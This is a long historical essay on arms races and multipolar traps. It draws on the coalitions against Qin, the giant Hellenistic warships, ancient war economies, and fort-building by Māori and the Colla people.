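Qin's six targets never all fought on the same side. The membership lists of their alliances overstate how many states fought, since Yan and Chu joined the first alliance but sent no troops.

Free-riding of this kind can be modelled as a prisoner's dilemma with six players. Suppose each army that joins raises the chance of stopping Qin by 10 percentage points, stopping Qin is worth 20 to every king, and a king loses 3 by sending an army. A king who sends one gains 2 from the better odds but loses 3, so he stays at home whatever the others do. If all six sent armies, each would gain 12 and lose 3.

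A king who sent his army west also left his own border open to attack by his allies. Hui counted 27 wars among these six states, leaving out many smaller wars. States that lost land to Qin often tried to make up for it by taking some from a neighbour. Yan attacked Zhao in 251 BC, after Zhao had survived Changping and a long siege of its capital.

Qin was good at deepening these divisions. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about a third of a mile) if he would abandon his alliance with Qi. The king broke the alliance, but Qin gave him only six *li*. He attacked Qin in anger and lost, and Qi did not help him. At Changping, Zhao's army held out for two years, until Qin bribed officials at Zhao's court to have its capable commander dismissed. After the alliance of 247 BC drove Qin back, Qin paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the allied commander wanted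 the throne. Wei's king removed him and the alliance broke up.

The six states also disagreed for a long time about who the enemy was. Wei was the main threat until 341 BC, and then Qi was. In 284 BC, Qin joined the alliance that crushed Qi. Qi Haixia argues that the other states hit Wei and Qi harder than they hit Qin because those two broke an accepted rule by trying to annex major powers outright, while Qin took a few cities at a time and seemed less alarming.

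The idea is plausible, but Qi Haixia's own cases support it only weakly. The cases are eleven coalitions against Wei, Qi or Qin. Four of the five coalitions against a target that had violently annexed a large state succeeded, as did three of the six against a target that had not. One different result would remove most of the gap in success rates.

Qi Haixia also points out that no state did what Britain later did against Napoleon, when it kept fighting and paid others to join. The state of Qi was the obvious candidate because it was strong and lay on the far side of the system from Qin. But the defeat of 284 BC nearly destroyed Qi, and afterward it became neutral and took no part in the last three coalitions.

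China was not unusual in this respect. In *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making*, the political scientist Hui cites a comparison of eight historical systems of states, from the ancient Middle East to pre-Columbian America, in which balancing against the strongest state was weak in all eight.

The philosopher Han Fei, who lived through the last decades of the contest, thought Qin's rivals had no good choice left. A state that submitted to Qin would lose its land piece by piece, and one that joined the alliance against it would exhaust itself rescuing neighbours who were already beyond help. By then he may have been right. After 257 BC the other six states together were probably weaker than Qin, so even an alliance that they all honoured might not have saved them. They could have stopped Qin earlier by working together, but at that time they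 had more to gain, or thought they had, from robbing each other.

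## Why the Hellenistic kings built ever larger warships

The kings who divided Alexander's empire fought one another at sea for decades, and their largest ships kept growing. Ancient writers make clear that the kings competed, but they seldom say that a king built a bigger ship because a rival had one. Modern writers often explain the growth as a series of such responses, but the evidence for a race in size, rather than numbers, is mostly inference.

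### What the numbers meant

The standard Greek warship before Alexander was the trireme, or "three". Its rowers sat in groups of three, one at each of three levels, with one man to each oar. King's *Ptolemaic Navy* gives a trireme about 170 rowers, or about 28 of these groups on each side.

A "five" had five rowers in each group. According to *Exceptional Ancient Ships* (de Graauw, 2024), two men shared each oar on the upper two levels and one man pulled each oar on the lowest. With about 270 rowers, a "five" had 27 groups a side, so it could be as short as a trireme and still have 100 more rowers. Sharing oars also made crews easier to find, since only one man on each oar needed much skill.

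Historians call any ship larger than a "three" a polyreme. Murray (2017) admits in *Hellenistic and Roman republican naval warfare technology* that we don't know the basic specifications of most classes above the "five". A "sixteen" might have had six men on each top oar and five on each of the two oars below it. Nobody could have rowed from sixteen levels, so the phrase "sixteen banks of oars" in older translations must be wrong.

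This scheme can't explain the largest ships. No ancient warship seems to have had more than three levels of oars, and at most about eight men can work one oar, so a group could hold at most 24 rowers. The website Weapons and Warfare concludes that a "thirty" or a "forty" must have been two hulls joined by a broad deck.

The only surviving description of Ptolemy IV's "forty" supports this. Athenaeus copied it from a now-lost work by Callixeinus of Rhodes into *The Deipnosophists*, a book of learned dinner conversation from about AD 200. The ship was 280 cubits (about 420 feet) long and 38 cubits wide, with two prows, two sterns and seven rams. More than 4,000 men rowed it.

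Those figures would fit two "twenties" side by side, each with 50 groups of twenty men on each side (2 × 2 × 50 × 20 = 4,000). But half of the rowers would then have had to row in the gap between the hulls, which Michael Kulikowski, reviewing Murray's *The Age of Titans* in the London Review of Books, thinks difficult or even impossible. If only the outer sides had oars, each side needed 2,000 men, or at least 84 groups of 24. A ship of this length probably had room for them, but the name "forty" would then be hard to explain.

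Historians also disagree about which ships had double hulls. According to de Graauw's summary, Lionel Casson thought every ship larger than a "sixteen" had two hulls, Murray thinks the "twenty" did, and Michael Pitassi thinks it didn't.

The rowers of the "forty" could have manned 23 triremes, with 90 men left over. Callixeinus adds 400 other crew and at least 2,850 marines, which brings the total to more than 7,000. (Papalas, another reviewer of Murray's book, prints 25,800 marines, about nine times too many.)

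### What ancient writers say about each step

| Date (BC) | Builder | Largest ships | Reason in an ancient source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 399 | Dionysius I of Syracuse | "Fives" | War with Carthage |
| 315 | Antigonus | "Tens" | Ptolemy held the Phoenician ships |
| By 301 | Demetrius | A "thirteen" | None |
| About 288 | Demetrius | "Fifteens" and "sixteens" | To recover his father's empire |
| By 280 | Probably Lysimachus | The *Leontophoros* | None |
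| About 258 | Antigonus Gonatas | A flagship, perhaps an "eighteen" | None |
| Before 246 | Ptolemy II | A "twenty" and two "thirties" | His wealth and enthusiasm |
| About 220 | Ptolemy IV | A "forty" | Show |

Dionysius ruled the Greek city of Syracuse in Sicily, while Carthage held the west of the island. According to Diodorus Siculus, a historian of the first century BC, Dionysius attracted craftsmen from Italy, Greece and even Carthaginian territory, and had them make 140,000 shields and more than 200 new ships. They also developed the catapult. Diodorus says the ships included the first "fives", although the Roman writer Pliny credits someone else with inventing them. McArthur notes in *How to Name a Trireme* that mainland Greeks began building ships of this size only decades later.

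Dionysius was arming against Carthage, though not in response to a Carthaginian build-up. In Diodorus's account, he thought the moment favourable partly because a plague had weakened Carthage, and he also worried that his own subjects were moving to Carthaginian territory. In arming because his enemy looked weak, he was more like Qin in its later decades than like a ruler who feared his neighbour.

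Alexander showed that warships could help capture a fortified port. In 332 BC he took Tyre, on an island off what is now Lebanon, after a seven-month siege. His men lashed warships together in pairs to carry siege engines up to the sea walls. After his death, anyone who wanted to control the eastern Mediterranean needed to be able to take fortified harbours.

The best evidence of one king responding to another comes from 315 BC, when Antigonus was besieging Tyre. He had no fleet there because Ptolemy had kept the Phoenician ships in Egypt. Diodorus says that Seleucus, then Ptolemy's ally, sailed past the camp with a hundred fine ships, which dismayed Antigonus's allies. Antigonus promised them 500 ships by the end of the summer and set thousands of men to cutting and hauling timber. He got about 240, the largest of them "tens".

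This fits the definition of an arms race, although what Antigonus promised was more ships, not bigger ones.

Size seems to have mattered nine years later, when his son Demetrius beat Ptolemy off Salamis in Cyprus. Plutarch's *Life of Demetrius* gives Ptolemy's side 210 warships and Demetrius 190. But Diodorus says in *The Library of History* that Ptolemy had nothing larger than a "five", while Demetrius had "sevens". Ptolemy lost Cyprus, so he had a good military reason to want bigger ships. Ptolemy's son later owned dozens of them, but no surviving writer connects them to the defeat.

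### The story of Lysimachus's pique

The next ship in modern accounts of the rivalry is the *Leontophoros*, or "Lion-bearer". Kulikowski writes that Demetrius frightened off Lysimachus, who ruled Thrace, with a naval review, and that their encounter "triggered an arms race". Lysimachus then had the ship built "in a fit of pique and rivalry", according to Kulikowski. De Santis, in a popular article for Warfare History Network, also says that Lysimachus "answered" Demetrius with the ship, and that Demetrius's son then outdid Lysimachus.

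This story comes from two ancient passages. In the first, Plutarch says that Lysimachus brought an army against Demetrius, who was besieging Soli on the south coast of what is now Turkey. Lysimachus asked to see the siege engines and the ships under way. Demetrius showed him, and Lysimachus expressed his admiration and left. Plutarch doesn't say that he was frightened or built anything afterwards.

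The second passage comes from Memnon's history of Heraclea, a Greek city on the Black Sea. The history survives only in a Byzantine summary. Memnon calls the *Leontophoros* an "eight" and marvels at its size and beauty. It had 100 men in each line of rowers, 800 on each side, and carried 1,200 soldiers. It was one of the ships Heraclea had sent to Lysimachus's fleet. Memnon doesn't say who ordered it or why.

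Lysimachus may well have wanted a ship to match those of Demetrius, since he controlled Heraclea and hated Demetrius, but this motive is a guess. The ship's place in the sequence is also a guess, because "eight" is a small number for a vessel with 1,600 rowers. Murray proposes that it was two "eights" joined together, which other people might have called a "sixteen".

We know more about how the kings reacted to Demetrius's next project. By about 288 BC he was king of Macedonia and had laid keels for 500 ships at four ports. Plutarch says he meant to win back everything his father had ruled, and that Lysimachus, Ptolemy and Seleucus responded by forming a league and persuading a fourth king, Pyrrhus, to attack Macedonia too. Demetrius soon lost his kingdom.

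If Plutarch is right about his aim, Demetrius sought domination. Unlike Qin's neighbours, his rivals united in time to stop him. They also did not need to match his ships, because they could capture them. Ptolemy captured the "fifteen" in 285 BC, by de Graauw's account, and Lysimachus probably seized the fleet at Pella, according to an article on Weapons and Warfare.

### Antigonids against Ptolemies

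By 280 BC Lysimachus was dead, and his fleet belonged to Ptolemy Ceraunus, a half-brother of the new king of Egypt, Ptolemy II. This fleet defeated Demetrius's son, Antigonus Gonatas, when he tried to cross to Macedonia. Memnon writes that the *Leontophoros* fought best of its ships, so Gonatas had as much reason as any king to want a giant ship of his own.

He did acquire a famous flagship, the "sacred trireme". According to Athenaeus, he used it to beat Ptolemy II's commanders off the island of Cos and then dedicated it to Apollo. Modern writers usually call it an "eighteen". The travel writer Pausanias describes a ship at Delos with nine banks of oars below the deck, which may be the same one, but neither he nor Athenaeus gives the number eighteen. Athenaeus mentions the ship only to say that it was perhaps a quarter or a third of the size of other giant ships.

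Nobody knows whether Gonatas built this ship before or after Ptolemy II built his "twenty", because historians disagree about the year of the battle and Athenaeus gives no dates for Ptolemy's ships. So we can't tell who was responding to whom. They may have been responding to each other, as in any arms race, or Ptolemy may simply have had more money than he could otherwise spend.

Athenaeus explains it in roughly this way. He says that Ptolemy II was richer than many kings and threw himself into all his projects, so he surpassed the others in ships as well.

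The lack of surviving accounts of a race is weak evidence that there was none, because so much of the written record is lost. The complete part of Diodorus's history stops in 302 BC, just before the ships grew beyond "tens". A full account of the next sixty years might have contained several stories like the one about Antigonus at Tyre.

Still, ancient writers did notice when one ruler tried to outdo another, but none of them says this of the kings who built the "twenty", the "thirties" or the "forty". In a passage that Athenaeus takes from Polybius, Antiochus IV, a later Seleucid king, hears about games that a Roman general has held in Macedonia and sets out to surpass them with a bigger festival, in which tens of thousands of soldiers parade.

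The Antigonids and the Ptolemies were certainly rivals at sea, and both had very large ships. The evidence for an arms race in that sense is fairly good, but there is almost no evidence that the two sides built a series of ships, each in response to the one before.

### A race that didn't produce giants

Rome and Carthage were fighting at sea in the same decades, and their arms race is better documented. According to Polybius, the Romans decided in about 261 BC to build 100 "fives" and 20 "threes" because Carthage ruled the sea unopposed. They copied a Carthaginian "five" that had run aground. Both sides kept replacing lost fleets for the next twenty years, and Polybius puts the losses at about 700 Roman "fives" and 500 Carthaginian ones.

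Kulikowski is therefore wrong to say that the Roman Republic never built anything larger than a "three". The review of Murray's book in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review is more accurate in saying that most of Rome's larger ships were "fours" and "fives".

Rome and Carthage needed ships as badly as any Hellenistic king and responded to each other's fleets for a generation, but they stayed with the "five". De Santis suggests that they couldn't spare the men for larger ships. A "five" already needed about 300, and Rome was often short of trained rowers. Rivalry alone therefore doesn't explain why ships grow, so the Hellenistic kings must have had some further use for size.

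### Ptolemy II's fleet

Athenaeus lists Ptolemy II's larger ships by class. The last column below is a rough estimate based on the assumption that each ship had as many groups of rowers as a "five", so a "ten" would need twice as many men.

| Class | Ships | Rowers needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Thirty" | 2 | 3,240 |
| "Twenty" | 1 | 1,080 |
| "Thirteen" | 4 | 2,808 |
| "Twelve" | 2 | 1,296 |
| "Eleven" | 14 | 8,316 |
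| "Nine" | 30 | 14,580 |
| "Seven" | 37 | 13,986 |
| "Six" | 5 | 1,620 |
| "Five" | 17 | 4,590 |
| Total | 112 | 51,516 |

Athenaeus adds that there were twice as many ships of the smaller classes, from "fours" down, which makes 224 more and a fleet of 336. He also says that Ptolemy sent more than 4,000 ships to the islands and cities he ruled, which King considers a great exaggeration. De Santis gives Ptolemy three "thirties", but Athenaeus has two.

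Ptolemy probably never had all of these ships at sea together. King reports an estimate by the historian Christelle Fischer-Bovet that the whole navy employed 45,000 to 50,000 men in peacetime and 70,000 to 80,000 in war. The 112 big ships alone would have needed more rowers than the peacetime figure, without counting marines or the crews of the 224 smaller ships. They probably needed even more rowers than this suggests, since the largest ships were also longer. Many of the ships must have spent most of their time in sheds, or the list may include ships that were no longer fit for use.

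The list still shows where the effort went. "Sevens" and "nines" make up 67 of the 112 ships, or 60 per cent, and only three ships are larger than a "thirteen". A king who cared only about display could have built a few giants and saved the rest of the money. Ptolemy, or the father who left him part of the fleet, seems to have thought medium-sized polyremes were worth having in large numbers.

### Were they built to attack harbours?

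In *The Age of Titans*, Murray argues that the big ships were for ramming, and above all for attacking and defending harbours. He rejects the view historians used to hold, that the ships were platforms for soldiers and catapults and that Hellenistic sea battles were land battles fought on decks.

One explanation starts with the Athenian siege of Syracuse in 415–413 BC. Athenian captains usually won by rowing round an enemy ship and ramming its side, but they had no room to do this in the harbour. The Syracusans strengthened their bows and rammed head-on. In a head-on collision, the heavier ship with the stronger bow has the advantage, and better rowing matters much less.

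Murray also has physical evidence. In 1980 divers found a bronze ram at Athlit, on the coast of Israel. It weighs 465 kilograms and was cast in a single piece that could survive a heavy impact. Scholars at first assumed that it came from one of the giant warships. Murray compared it with the stone sockets in Octavian's monument to his victory at Actium, which were cut to fit rams from Antony's ships. Some of the sockets are much too large for the Athlit ram. Murray concluded that the ram came from only a "four", and that the rams in the largest sockets must have been enormous.

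The sockets are good evidence that big ships could ram, and that someone paid for rams fit for use. They don't show what the builders expected to hit. A strong bow would help against the boom across a besieged harbour's entrance, or in the open sea, where Demetrius won at Salamis. The largest ships at Actium were only "tens", according to ancient accounts, so the sockets provide no direct evidence about a "twenty" or a "thirty".

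Armies could surround an inland city, but a port could hold out for as long as ships brought it food. To capture one, the kings had to close the harbour, keep relief out and, if possible, attack the walls from the water. The engineer Philo of Byzantium covered this kind of fighting in a siege manual he wrote in about 220 BC. Murray pictures smaller, faster ships protecting the polyremes while the larger ships broke through a barrier or brought catapults within range of a wall.

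This would also explain why the Ptolemies in particular built so many. Egypt was fairly safe from invasion by land, and its kings held a chain of fortified ports from Cyprus to the Aegean. King notes that Egypt had no good ship timber, so Ptolemy needed a fleet to hold places like Cyprus partly because Cyprus supplied the wood for his ships. Other kings had reason to worry, because a navy that can relieve a friendly port can also blockade a hostile one, much as the British navy threatened Germany in Jervis's example.

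Murray may underrate the importance of soldiers. The *Leontophoros* carried 1,200 soldiers and 1,600 rowers, or three soldiers for every four rowers. The "forty" had almost the same proportion. A Roman "five" carried about 120 soldiers and 270 rowers, or fewer than two for every four. The larger ships' many soldiers would be useful for storming a harbour wall, but they could also board an enemy ship, as the older theory supposed.

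Attacking a harbour may not have required very large ships either. When Demetrius besieged Rhodes in 305 BC, he put catapults and tall towers on cargo ships fastened together in pairs. When the Romans attacked Syracuse in 213 BC, they joined ordinary "fives" in the same way, removed the inner oars and mounted scaling ladders on top. Both attacks from the sea failed, so perhaps larger ships would have done better. But the attackers evidently thought they could improvise a platform when they needed one.

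Murray's explanation best fits the "sevens" to "thirteens" that filled Ptolemy II's fleet, and it fits Demetrius's "sixteen" reasonably well. It would be stronger if some ancient account showed a very large polyreme breaking into a harbour. Murray doesn't apply it to the "forty", which he thinks Ptolemy IV built for show.

### Ships for show

Plutarch also distinguishes between ships built to fight and ships built for show. He says the beauty of Demetrius's ships did not hinder them in battle, and that their speed and effectiveness were more remarkable than their size. He describes Ptolemy IV's "forty" as "merely for show". It hardly differed from a building on land, and its crew could move it only with difficulty and danger.

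Plutarch lived about 300 years after Ptolemy IV and nearly 400 after Demetrius, and he liked to draw contrasts. His praise of the "sixteen" could come from an admirer of Demetrius. But Callixeinus's description of the "forty" supports Plutarch's account. The ship had animal figures at least 18 feet high at the bow and stern, and a painted pattern of ivy leaves ran down to the keel. A crowd cheered and blew trumpets at its launch.

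The cradle used to launch Ptolemy IV's "forty" took as much timber as fifty "fives", while Athenaeus lists only 17 "fives" in Ptolemy II's fleet. A king worried about an enemy fleet would hardly have used that much timber to launch one ship, or given it rowers who could have manned fourteen "fives". Athenaeus says that a Phoenician later found a cheaper method. He dug a trench beside the harbour, let in the sea to float the ship, and then pumped the water out to leave it resting on beams.

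The kings had reason to put on a show because none of Alexander's successors inherited his throne by right. Kulikowski suggests that they hoped prestige would in time turn into legitimacy. Their audience included their own soldiers, their rivals and the Greek cities that had to choose between kings. Callixeinus says that Ptolemy II paraded 57,600 infantry, 23,200 cavalry and a gold wand 135 feet long at a festival in Alexandria.

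A King Ptolemy honoured the naval architect Pyrgoteles for his large warships with a statue in the temple of Aphrodite at Paphos, in Cyprus. Kulikowski says that this was Ptolemy IV and the ships were a "thirty" and the "forty", while King says it was Ptolemy II and the ships were a "twenty" and a "thirty". King is almost certainly right, since the index of inscriptions at Attalus dates the statue's base to 282–246 BC, the reign of Ptolemy II, and the "twenty" and the "thirty" were the two largest classes in his fleet.

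Rulers also built giant ships when they had no enemy in view. Hiero II of Syracuse built a grain ship with a library, a gymnasium, gardens and a floor mosaic of the *Iliad*. He armed it with eight towers and a catapult that threw stones of three talents (about 80 kilograms). Then he found that no harbour in Sicily was large enough for it. Egypt was short of grain, so he renamed the ship the *Alexandrian* and sent it to King Ptolemy as a present. Dionysius, who ruled Syracuse more than a century earlier, had done something similar. McArthur thinks he gave Athens a warship and some catapult bolts to show a new ally what he could do.

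Building ships for display can still be competitive. Suppose prestige goes to whichever king has the largest ship. A king who builds a "twenty" holds it until someone builds a "thirty", and by then both have spent a fortune but only one has the prestige. If both stopped building, they would keep their money and rank no lower. That would be a multipolar trap but not an arms race, because the ships wouldn't need to add military strength.

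Display could also have served as a threat. An expensive ship with no practical use is convincing evidence that its owner has money to waste, and a rival might hesitate to fight a long war with him. De Graauw wonders whether the "forty" was mainly a deterrent. This is hard to test, because when a deterrent succeeds there is no battle to study. The closest example is Lysimachus's visit to Soli, but the ships Demetrius showed him were usable.

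### Why nobody answered the "forty"

No one is known to have built a "forty" in reply to Ptolemy IV's, or even another "thirty", though it should have alarmed the other kings if they were racing for size. Ptolemy's most dangerous enemy was the Seleucid king Antiochus III, whom he fought on land at Raphia, near Gaza, in 217 BC. (Papalas names the wrong Antiochus.) A ship that could barely leave harbour would have made no difference there, so Antiochus had no reason to copy it.

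The Antigonid king, Philip V, turned to smaller ships instead. According to Polybius, he had about a hundred light galleys built soon afterwards, on a pattern that Illyrian pirates used, because he wanted to move soldiers quickly. He kept some big ships as well, and his flagship was a "ten" when he fought the fleets of Rhodes and Pergamon off Chios in 201 BC. It rammed a much smaller vessel and stuck fast, and two enemy ships then wrecked it. He also lost a "nine", a "seven" and a "six" that day.

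Murray attributes the end of the polyremes to changes in strategy and to expense that the kings could not sustain. The expense must have mattered a good deal, because a king had to feed and pay thousands of rowers for ships that were useful mainly in sieges and needed an escort of smaller ships even there. As the kingdoms lost territory, they could afford fewer of these ships. Rome, which preferred to win its wars on land, also limited the fleets of the kings it defeated.

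Kulikowski thinks Murray's theory solves an old puzzle about the last of these fleets. Before Actium, Antony kept Cleopatra with him in Greece, although her presence gave his enemies excellent propaganda. When he had to break out of the gulf where Octavian had trapped him, he tried to take his heavy ships too. Kulikowski believes Antony needed her polyremes because he meant to invade Italy, which he could do only by capturing a port such as Brundisium or Tarentum. The idea is attractive, but Antony also depended on Cleopatra for money and supplies, which would have been reason enough to keep her close.

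A "sixteen" that belonged to the kings of Macedonia outlasted almost all the other giant warships. They still had it when Rome abolished their monarchy in 168 BC, and it was perhaps the one that Demetrius had built 120 years earlier. The victorious Roman general sailed this royal flagship up the Tiber. In 149 BC, when Carthage handed over 300 children of its leading families as hostages, the Romans locked them up in the ship's dock.

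## How far these societies were free of markets and profit

Neither the Chinese kingdoms nor Alexander's successors had capitalist economies, but many people in both places got rich from war. Someone who blames profit for arms races could argue that these people pushed their rulers into them. To judge that, we need to know who was making money, and whether rivals also built up their defences in societies without money.

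### Soldiers for hire

Kings hired many of the soldiers who fought over Alexander's empire. A mercenary expected roughly one drachma (a silver coin of about 4.3 grams) a day, so a large army needed a great deal of coin. According to the handbook chapter *Royal Hellenistic Coinages*, mints used some 300 dies in about twenty years to strike the fronts of gold staters in the name of Alexander's father, Philip II. If each die struck 20,000 coins, a common assumption, and a stater was worth 20 drachmas, these coins could have paid about 16,000 men every day for twenty years. The true output could easily have been half or twice that, and Philip also used gold to bribe Greek politicians.

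Kings had to compete for these men. When Antigonus invaded Egypt in 306 BC, Ptolemy sent boats along the river to offer 200 drachmas to any ordinary soldier who deserted and a talent (6,000 drachmas) to any officer. Diodorus says so many accepted that Antigonus had to drive the boats off with archers and catapults. Dionysius of Syracuse had bid for foreign craftsmen in much the same way. In the third century BC, a ruler of Pergamon, in what is now western Turkey, ended a mutiny by signing a contract with his mercenaries that set the price of their grain and wine and provided for their orphans.

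Soldiers also fought for plunder. The Silver Shields, a corps of Alexander's veterans, lost their baggage train to Antigonus in a battle in the winter of 317–316 BC, and with it their wives, their children and everything they had looted over many years. They handed over their own general to Antigonus to get it all back.

The most valuable plunder was often people. Diodorus says that when Alexander destroyed the Greek city of Thebes in 335 BC, he sold more than 30,000 captives for 440 talents. That is about 88 drachmas each, or three months of a soldier's pay. When Demetrius sailed to besiege Rhodes thirty years later, nearly a thousand private trading vessels followed his fleet, because nobody had plundered the island for many years.

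But those traders came because Demetrius had already decided to attack, and mercenaries didn't choose their employers' enemies. The kings could also raise men without paying them a daily wage, as the Ptolemies did by giving many soldiers farms in Egypt. Hiring probably made the contest more expensive, since each king had to match what the others offered, but it is less likely to have started the contest.

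### Merchants in China

The Chinese kingdoms relied more on conscripts, so they needed less coin for wages, but they still issued plenty of it. Han, Zhao and Wei cast bronze coins shaped like small spades, Qi and Yan cast theirs in the shape of knives, and Qin issued round ones from about 336 BC.

In about 223 BC, two men in the Qin army that was conquering Chu wrote home to ask for money and clothes. Archaeologists found their letters in a grave at Shuihudi, in central China. One asked his mother to send clothes if cloth was cheap at home, and otherwise to send cash so that he could buy cloth where he was. Qin's soldiers could therefore use markets on campaign, but partly at their families' expense.

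Private fortunes existed too. Sima Qian mentions an ironmaster in Zhao's capital who was as rich as a king. Qin deported another ironmaster from Zhao to the south-west, where he found ore and made a second fortune.

Shang Yang's followers disliked wealth from trade because a man who could live by trade had less reason to farm or fight. The *Book of Lord Shang* proposes banning merchants from buying grain, taxing wine and meat until they cost ten times as much, and closing the inns. Sima Qian says that Shang Yang's laws enslaved people who became poor through trade or idleness. In 214 BC, the First Emperor sent merchants and runaways to fight in the far south.

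Qin still made use of the desire for gain. In another passage, the *Book of Lord Shang* argues that a state is invincible when profit can come from only one source. The state was to be that source, and it rewarded farming and fighting. A Qin soldier who cut off a head for a grant of land was seeking profit, but not through a market.

Lü Buwei is the best example of a merchant who gained power anyway. *Lü Buwei*, a reference entry, describes a rich trader of no noble birth who used his fortune to enter Qin politics, became chancellor and organised campaigns that greatly enlarged the kingdom. The South China Morning Post retells a story in which he met a neglected Qin prince who was living in Zhao as a hostage. He asked his father what return farming would bring, and his father said tenfold, while gems would bring a hundredfold. In the ancient version, the return on putting a ruler on his throne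 was too large to count.

The Chinese Text Project discounts some of these private conversations because they come from Han dynasty writers who openly criticised both Lü and Qin. Even if this one took place, it describes Lü leaving trade for something better. As chancellor, he received the revenue of 100,000 households, which is how a great noble got rich. He can't have started Qin's expansion, since Qin had been attacking its neighbours for about a century when he took office in 249 BC.

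### Armies, coins and slaves

In *Debt* (2011), the anthropologist David Graeber argued that armies and markets were parts of a single "military-coinage-slavery complex". Kings paid soldiers in coin and demanded taxes in the same coin. To get those coins, farmers had to sell something to the soldiers, or to someone who had already sold to them. The silver came from mines worked by captives, whom the armies supplied.

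Kings usually controlled the gold and silver mines, yet they stamped the metal, handed it out and then demanded it back as tax. *Debt*, an essay by Graeber in Eurozine, argues that they did this because the tax forced everyone to get coins, which encouraged markets, and kings found markets convenient. Early markets often followed armies or grew up beside military posts. Without markets, a king with 50,000 soldiers might have needed almost as many people and animals to find and carry the army's supplies.

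Graeber used Alexander as his main example. He cited an estimate that Alexander's army of 120,000 men needed half a ton of silver a day for wages, or about a drachma per man. He also supposed that most survivors of the siege of Tyre ended up in the mines.

If this is right, it's hard to apply Brenner's distinction between growing rich by force and growing rich by production to the Hellenistic kings. Their wars created markets, which helped to supply the next war. This may also have pushed them to keep fighting. Suppose a king covers half his army's wages with plunder and the sale of captives. If he makes peace, he loses that income but still owes the wages. He then has to raise taxes, start another war or dismiss soldiers his rival can hire.

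Like a company with large debts, the king can't simply stay as he is. But he can solve his problem by plundering others. Neither he nor his subjects are forced to produce goods more cheaply than their competitors, and Wood considered that pressure the essential feature of capitalism.

Critics have found mistakes in Graeber's book. Savage Minds' *DeLong and the economists on Debt, Chapter 12* (2013) reports that the economist Brad DeLong liked some of it enough to consider assigning it to students, but objected to passages such as one about the founding of Apple. Graeber wrote that engineers who had broken from IBM founded Apple in the 1980s, but Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak started it in 1976, and neither came from IBM. DeLong's examples concern the modern world, so they are a reason to check Graeber's claims about antiquity, but not to reject them.

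The ancient part also has weaknesses. Assyria conquered much of the Middle East largely before coins existed, so a big army didn't need them. The historian Christopher Howgego argued in 1990 that ancient states struck coins for many purposes besides paying troops. The kings of Pergamon, for instance, also used coinage to bind the cities of their kingdom together.

Private investors, rather than kings, ran some of the mines. In Athens, they leased silver mines from the city and worked them with slaves they had bought or hired. Xenophon says that the general Nicias hired out 1,000 slaves to the mines for an obol (a sixth of a drachma) a day each, which would have earned him about ten talents a year. So private profit was part of the system from the start. Graeber's account describes Alexander and his successors fairly well, but Qin less well, because Qin depended so heavily on conscription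 and grain.

### Were these market economies?

Historians disagree about how much markets mattered in the Greek world. In *The Ancient Economy* (1973), Moses Finley argued that rich Greeks and Romans cared more about status than about productive investment, and that no large, connected market set prices across the Mediterranean. More recently, Josiah Ober and Alain Bresson have argued that Greek cities specialised, traded in bulk and grew richer for several centuries. Athens, for example, depended heavily on imported grain.

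Even if Ober and Bresson are right, this was not capitalism in the sense that matters here. An Athenian potter needed the market to eat, but most people in the Greek world farmed, and a farmer who produced less than his neighbours did not usually lose his land to a higher bidder. The Hellenistic kingdoms therefore show that an arms race can happen without capitalism, but they show that it can happen without a great deal of commerce only if Finley was right.

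### Māori forts

For that we need people who had no money. They usually left no written records either, so most of the evidence comes from archaeology.

Māori settled New Zealand in the late thirteenth century and had neither coins nor metal tools before Europeans arrived. From about 1500 they built settlements called pā, fortified with ditches, banks and rows of pointed posts. Archaeologists have recorded more than 7,000 pā.

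*The chronology of Waikato pā* (McBride 2024) reviews the rival explanations. The most common is that New Zealand's cool climate allowed only one crop of kūmara, or sweet potato, a year, so a community that lost its store in a raid lost both its food and the next year's seed. Another, from the archaeologist Mark Allen, is that chiefs gained power by protecting people who farmed good land. Māori also fought to restore *mana*, or standing, after an insult.

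The dates are too poor to show which of these explanations is right. In a 1996 survey, the archaeologist Matthew Schmidt found that only 60 of 317 radiocarbon dates, from 49 of 132 pā, were good enough to use. Around 1550 and 1750 the level of radioactive carbon in the air hardly changed, so samples from different decades can give the same reading.

McBride got round this by dating several groups of rings from each post and matching them to known changes in atmospheric carbon. At best, this dates the tree's felling to within about six years. It worked for 20 posts from six pā. According to New Zealand Geographic's *The Pā Builders*, the dates show building in the 1500s, none in the 1600s and more from the early 1700s. McBride thinks newcomers first used pā to claim contested land, a calmer century followed, and conflict then returned.

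Twenty posts is a small sample, though. Researchers have used family trees to date Waikato stories of war, and a cluster of them falls between 1600 and 1640, when McBride found no sign of building. Either people fought without adding new palisades or the posts from those years haven't been found.

Pōnui Island, near Auckland, is only about eight kilometres by four but has 23 pā, some of which may have been built in response to others. The archaeologist Geoffrey Irwin concluded that the island passed some threshold of stress in the early sixteenth century and that its people then fortified it quickly. An arms race could produce this pattern, because the first few forts would make groups without one easier targets. But McBride objects that Irwin had only 24 dates for 19 of these sites, none precise enough to support such an exact history, and nobody knows which pā came first.

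The clearest Māori arms race came after European contact, and it involved a market. From the 1810s, groups traded flax, pork and potatoes for muskets because their enemies were also getting muskets. This trade let them arm much faster than before.

### Hilltop forts before the Inca

The Colla lived north-west of Lake Titicaca, in what is now Peru, until the Inca conquered them in about 1450. They had no coins either. Arkush (2008), in *War, Chronology, and Causality in the Titicaca Basin*, mapped 44 of their hilltop forts, or pukaras, and dated samples from 15. Some samples were grass from the mortar of defensive walls, whose age shows when people built or repaired the walls.

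Tiwanaku, the state that had dominated the southern part of the lake basin, collapsed in about AD 1000. Only three of the 15 forts were in use before about 1275, and none of those was large. At least nine were in use during the next century or so, and five more date from after 1400. As in China, severe competition came centuries after central power had gone, which suggests that the lack of a common authority was not enough to make neighbours arm.

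The walls of Pucarani, the strongest of the later forts, reach 5.6 metres high and 4.6 metres thick. Most forts had several walls, usually 15 to 30 metres apart. A sling could reach at least 50 metres, so defenders behind an inner wall could hit anyone who got past the outer one. People kept thickening walls and blocking doorways long after building them. Arkush found that the forts grew larger and apparently stronger over time, but with only three early forts to compare, only the increase in size is statistically significant.

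Drought probably helped to start the raiding, which was one way to cope with a failed harvest. Ice cores from a nearby glacier point to dry periods in the late thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, though two ways of reading the ice give different dates. Arkush argues that if some groups raided often enough, others had to do the same or suffer constant attacks. That is a multipolar trap, and it didn't depend on shareholders or even coins.

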